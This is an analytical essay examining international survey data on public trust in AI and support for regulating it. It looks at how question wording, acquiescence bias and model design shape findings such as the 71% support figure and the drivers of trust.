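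In most countries, the three most trusted institutions were universities, international research organisations and defence forces. In Japan, South Korea and South Africa, technology companies replaced defence forces in the top three. Views of governments varied most. In China, 99% had at least moderate confidence in the government, though some people may have been reluctant to criticise it. By contrast, 52% of South Africans, 49% of Americans, 47% of Japanese and 45% of Britons had little or no confidence in theirs. Finns had more confidence in their government (73% at least moderate) than in technology or commercial companies (60–64%), while Germans trusted their government least of all the institutions.

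In their 2025 study, Gillespie and colleagues left out defence forces and added healthcare institutions. They also split the results by type of economy and found considerable differences.

| Body | High confidence, advanced economies | High confidence, emerging economies | Low confidence, advanced economies | Low confidence, emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 58% | 15% | 12% |
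| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 47% | 22% | 20% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 55% | 36% | 16% |
| Government | 26% | 39% | 42% | 35% |
| Commercial organisations | 23% | 39% | 40% | 25% |

Respondents in emerging economies trusted big technology companies with AI almost as much as universities, and more than hospitals. The idea that people trust academics with AI but distrust the industry therefore fits rich countries much better than emerging ones, at least among members of online panels.

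Confidence in technology companies may have fallen in some rich countries. In 2022, 63% of Australians and 61% of Canadians had at least moderate confidence in them, and by the 2025 study both figures were below 60%. But the 2025 question was about "big" technology companies, with examples such as Meta and Google, and this change in wording alone could have lowered the ratings.

More recent reports are also unfavourable to companies. *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand*, by the Australian pollster Roy Morgan, describes growing distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI and Palantir. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. *The hidden reason AI rollouts are falling short* (Campbell, 2026) reports that 29% of consumers worldwide trust companies to use AI responsibly. This is close to the 28% who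 had high or complete confidence in commercial organisations in 2022, and far below the share who had at least moderate confidence. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the "high" figures are closer to what people usually mean by trust.

### What the 71% measures

The finding that 71% of people think AI needs regulation is based on the share who disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is *not* needed.

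Because of this wording, the true figure could well be higher than 71%. Agreeing meant saying that regulation was unnecessary, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements should have lowered the figure. Some people may also have missed the "not" and given the opposite of their real view. When a clear majority is on one side, such mistakes mostly shrink that majority.

But someone who thinks existing privacy and product safety laws cover AI well enough could disagree that regulation is unnecessary, and so could someone who wants a ban. The 71% figure therefore shows that most people rejected having no regulation, but not how many wanted more than they already had or how strict they wanted it to be.

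The share of people who wanted AI regulated ranged from 47% in India to 83% in Israel. The next lowest shares after India's were in China (56%) and Singapore (62%), and every other country was at 65% or above. The United States was at 67%, the same as France and slightly higher than Germany, although Americans are often thought to be more hostile to regulation than Europeans.

Between 64% and 70% of people supported each of four options for who should regulate AI: the government or existing regulators, a new dedicated AI regulator, industry, and co-regulation by government and industry. The researchers asked about each option separately, so people could support all four. The questions were worded positively, so people's tendency to agree regardless of the question would have raised these figures.

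Countries differed more on who should regulate AI than on whether it should be regulated. The Dutch favoured government and existing regulators (74%). Only about half of Israelis supported a dedicated AI regulator, the lowest share of any country surveyed, although Israel had the strongest demand for regulation. In South Africa, 73% supported a dedicated regulator and 54% supported regulation by government, which fits South Africans' low confidence in their government. In Japan, more people wanted industry to regulate AI (61%) than government (55%).

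KPMG's James Mabbott told iTnews that many Australians would like an independent AI regulator. In the survey, 72% of Australians supported one, and the same share supported regulation by the government or existing regulators. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so the results don't favour creating a new body over giving the existing ones more to do.

Demand for regulation barely changed after ChatGPT's release. In the original 17 countries, 71% of people thought regulation was needed in both the 2023 and 2025 studies. Across all 47 countries in the 2025 study, 70% thought it was needed, 17% did not and 13% were unsure. India was again the lowest, at 48%, and Finland was the highest, at 86%.

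Gillespie and colleagues print the 2025 statement in a positive form, that regulation of AI "is needed", but respondents almost certainly saw the negative version again, which the researchers then reversed for the chart. The average answer they give for 2024 is 2.6 on a seven-point scale. If 71% of people had agreed, by choosing 5 or above, the average would have been at least about 3.8. The matching 71% therefore can't be taken as evidence that the wording hardly matters.

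The 2025 survey also included some positively worded proposals. International laws and regulation had 76% support, more than any national option, and 88% wanted laws to stop the spread of AI-generated misinformation. Support for misinformation laws was probably higher than the 70% support for regulating AI in general partly because of the wording and partly because it is easier to want a law against a specific harm.

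### Indians who rejected regulation and supported it

In India, 39% agreed that AI regulation is not needed, yet 85% supported co-regulation by government and industry. Since only 15% did not support co-regulation, at least 24% of respondents, or about 240 people in a sample of 1,000, must have agreed with both statements.

This could be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and other answers from India also suggest it. Between 81% and 85% supported each of the four types of regulator, so at least 31% supported all four. In a separate question about emotions, 87% felt relaxed about AI and 56% felt fearful, so at least 43% reported both. That combination is harder to explain than being hopeful and worried.

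These answers could be consistent. A person could think regulation unnecessary but prefer co-regulation if it has to happen. "Not needed" could also mean that no *further* regulation is needed, and 80% of Indians thought current safeguards were sufficient. In the 2025 survey, most Indians agreed that there was already too much regulation of AI. That fits this reading, but it could also reflect a tendency to agree with survey statements.

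These explanations work less well for the 81% who supported a dedicated AI regulator. At least 20% of Indians both agreed that regulation was not needed and wanted such a regulator. Much of this overlap probably comes from people who misread the question or tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say. If so, India's 47% is too low, and Indians are closer to everyone else on regulation than the ranking suggests.

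### Safeguards and assurance measures

In 2022, 39% of people thought current regulations, laws and safeguards were sufficient to make AI use safe. Agreement was lowest in Japan (13%) and South Korea (17%) and highest in India (80%) and China (74%).

In the 2025 study, 43% of people agreed that the rules for AI were adequate, with 37% agreeing in advanced economies and 55% in emerging ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, concluded that the rules were "falling short of public expectations". That conclusion depends on counting the 19% who were neutral as dissatisfied, since only 38% disagreed that the rules were adequate. It is better supported in advanced economies. In Finland, for example, 57% disagreed and 23% agreed.

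In the same survey, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, so at least 26% considered the rules adequate without knowing of any. Awareness was highest in China, at 49%, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, although the European Union had by then adopted its AI Act, which applies there. The answers about whether the rules were adequate are probably better evidence of how safe people felt than of what they thought of the law.

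The researchers also asked about assurance measures, steps an organisation can take to show that its AI is reliable and that someone is accountable for it. In 2022, 75% said such measures would make them more willing to trust an AI system. In the 2025 study, 83% did. In the original 17 countries alone, the recalculated figure rose from 72% to 80%, with an increase in every country. Trust fell in most of these countries over the same period, so people may have wanted more protection because they had more to worry about.

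In 2025 the most popular of the eight measures was a right to opt out of having one's data used (86%). Monitoring for accuracy, staff training and human ability to override the system each reached 84%. Assurance by an independent third party was the least popular, at 74%. This is the measure closest to what a firm like KPMG sells, so its low ranking is some evidence that the sponsor's interests did not shape the results.

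All these figures are people's predictions of how they would react. It is easy to say that monitoring would raise one's trust, and few people would say it made no difference. In practice they might not notice a certificate, might not believe it, or might take it as a sign that the system was dangerous. The ranking of the measures is probably more informative than the percentages.

### The model of what drives trust

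Gillespie and colleagues grouped survey answers into four possible drivers of trust and compared them using a structural equation model. The institutional driver combines the belief that current safeguards are sufficient with confidence in the bodies that develop and govern AI. The other three are the benefits people expect, the risks that concern them, and their knowledge of AI. The model estimates how strongly each driver is associated with trust when the other three are held constant, and how strongly trust is associated with acceptance of AI.

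| Association | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and trust | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Benefits and trust | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Risks and trust | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Knowledge and trust | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Trust and acceptance | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Researchers normally standardise such coefficients to compare them. If the 0.50 is standardised, then among people with the same knowledge, expected benefits and concerns, those whose institutional score is one standard deviation higher would tend to have trust half a standard deviation higher.

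The coefficient linking trust to acceptance fell from 0.87 in the 2023 model to 0.43 in the 2025 model, probably because the 2025 model also links each driver to acceptance directly, rather than because trust became half as important. For institutions, the direct link is 0.17, and adding the route through trust (0.62 × 0.43) gives a total of about 0.44. In the 2023 model, the route through trust alone (0.50 × 0.87) also comes to about 0.44. For benefits, the same calculation gives about 0.32 in both years.

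So the pattern is stable, and it held in a much larger set of countries. The harder question is what it means.

Part of the institutional coefficient probably comes from asking about nearly the same thing twice. The safeguards questions in 2025 included whether there were "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI and whether the law helps ensure that its use is safe. The trust side of the 2025 model included perceived trustworthiness, which covers whether AI is safe and secure. Someone who feels that AI is safe would score high on both sides without having any view about institutions. Consistent with this, the safeguards questions correlated with trust at 0.67, while the questions about confidence in organisations, which don't mention safety or comfort, correlated with it at 0.54.

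The way people use rating scales could also produce some of this ranking. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will report high trust, large benefits, good safeguards and serious risks. This strengthens every positive association in the model and hides part of the negative association between risks and trust. That fits the results, in which the two strongest drivers are positive and the risk coefficient is tiny. But knowledge has a positive association with trust that is still weak, so scale habits can't be the whole explanation.

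### Whether better regulation would raise trust

According to iTnews, the 2023 report called for more regulation. Gillespie and colleagues have since made a similar case in more detail. They consider the institutional pathway the most important route to trust and conclude that an effective regulatory framework should support AI adoption. They also suggest that governments and companies work with universities, which people trust more than either, and that AI education could make people more aware of existing laws.

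A fair amount of evidence supports the report's view that safeguards increase trust in AI. The institutional driver was the strongest in both models, and the report cites earlier research in which laws and standards reassured people about other technologies. Most people said that assurance measures would increase their trust. Across the 17 countries in the 2022 survey, the correlation between the share of people who found safeguards sufficient and the share willing to trust AI is about 0.9, or about 0.7 without India and China.

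The researchers measured everything at one moment, so the data can't show that better regulation would *cause* trust to rise. They fit equally well with people who already trust AI assuming that it is properly regulated, which seems at least as likely given that 83% were unaware of any AI law. General trust in institutions could also produce both trust in AI and confidence in its regulation. A trusting person will tend to think well of the government, the law and AI, and a new AI law won't make a distrustful person more trusting in general.

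The follow-up survey doesn't establish whether regulation increases trust. Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating of current rules stayed at 4.0 out of 7 across the 17 countries while trust fell, so something other than opinions about regulation must explain most of the fall. In Germany, the share who considered the rules adequate fell from 41% to 31%, even though the EU adopted the AI Act in between. This suggests that passing a law is not enough to reassure people, but it is a weak test of regulation because most of the Act's requirements did not yet apply and few Germans knew of any AI law.

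An experiment would test the advice much more directly than the model does. The researchers randomly assigned the type of AI that each person read about, and they could have varied the protections in the same way, for example by telling half the respondents that an independent body audits the system. A difference in trust between the two halves would then be due to the audit, although respondents would still be reacting to a description.

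Most people in 16 of the 17 countries rejected the idea that AI needs no regulation. Governments can regulate AI in response to that opinion, or to its risks, whether or not regulation makes people more willing to rely on AI.
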